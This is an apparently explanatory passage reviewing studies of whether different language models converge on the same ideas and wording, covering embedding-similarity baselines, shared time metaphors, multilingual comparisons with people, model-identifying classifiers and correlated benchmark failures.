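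These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues took as the original study's threshold for convergence. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share. Part of the effect therefore remains under the stricter baseline.

However, that 61% is weak evidence of similarity between models, because it comes from repeated responses by the same model. The averages between different models are 0.71 to 0.82, from about the new baseline to roughly 0.1 above it. The baseline may also be too strict, because it consists entirely of text by language models and so includes any style they share.

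To avoid relying on embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, and these shares overlap because some responses offered several metaphors. In responses from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Most models used the same idea rather than dividing between two, and a minority of responses contained a wide variety of others.

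The models' responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a common human choice. The researchers tried to collect human responses for comparison in a pilot, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

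*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares responses from 23 models in 13 languages with a human baseline. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for responses from different people. Most pairs of models were more alike than the human average, but in Basque the human responses were more alike than the models' responses. These results support the claim that models draw on a narrower range of ideas than people do, but they do not show that the range narrows as models become more capable.

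*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found a similar result without using embeddings. When models chose freely on 12 topics, two different models picked the same answer 37% of the time on average. Agreement rose for almost every pair when the models had a reason to match and fell for all but one pair when they had a reason to differ, so much of the agreement is a default that models can change. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that asking for original metaphors made the most common idea less dominant, though it did not clearly increase the number of ideas.

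### Similar ideas in recognisable words

A similarity score is high when two responses have much in common, whereas a classifier needs only a consistent difference between the models, however small. Suppose two models each compare time to a river in 80% of their metaphors. That comparison doesn't help a classifier tell which model wrote a response. But if one model begins with "Imagine" more often than the other, that habit and a few others like it can be enough to identify it.

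Different models' responses fall within a narrow range, but responses from the same model are even more alike. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, two responses from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for responses from different models.

Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight different models on average. They saw this as a sign of convergence, because all 50 would come from a single model if the models had nothing in common. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 responses chosen at random from the same pool would come from about 22 models, so even the most similar responses tend to come from the same models more often than chance would predict.

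Sun and colleagues' classifiers could still identify which model wrote most texts after they were paraphrased or translated, so wording is not the only clue. A model's mistakes can also help identify it. A single multiple-choice answer contains almost no style, but two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 will answer many questions differently, and a long enough list of answers could be enough to tell them apart.

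Models that express similar ideas do not necessarily make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. A chance-corrected measure of shared failure averaged 0.141 for the pairs whose texts were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. A distance based on how well two models' texts compress together was a better predictor, and the closest pairs by this measure shared more failures. Compression detects repeated sequences of characters, so the way models write may predict their shared failures better than the ideas they express.
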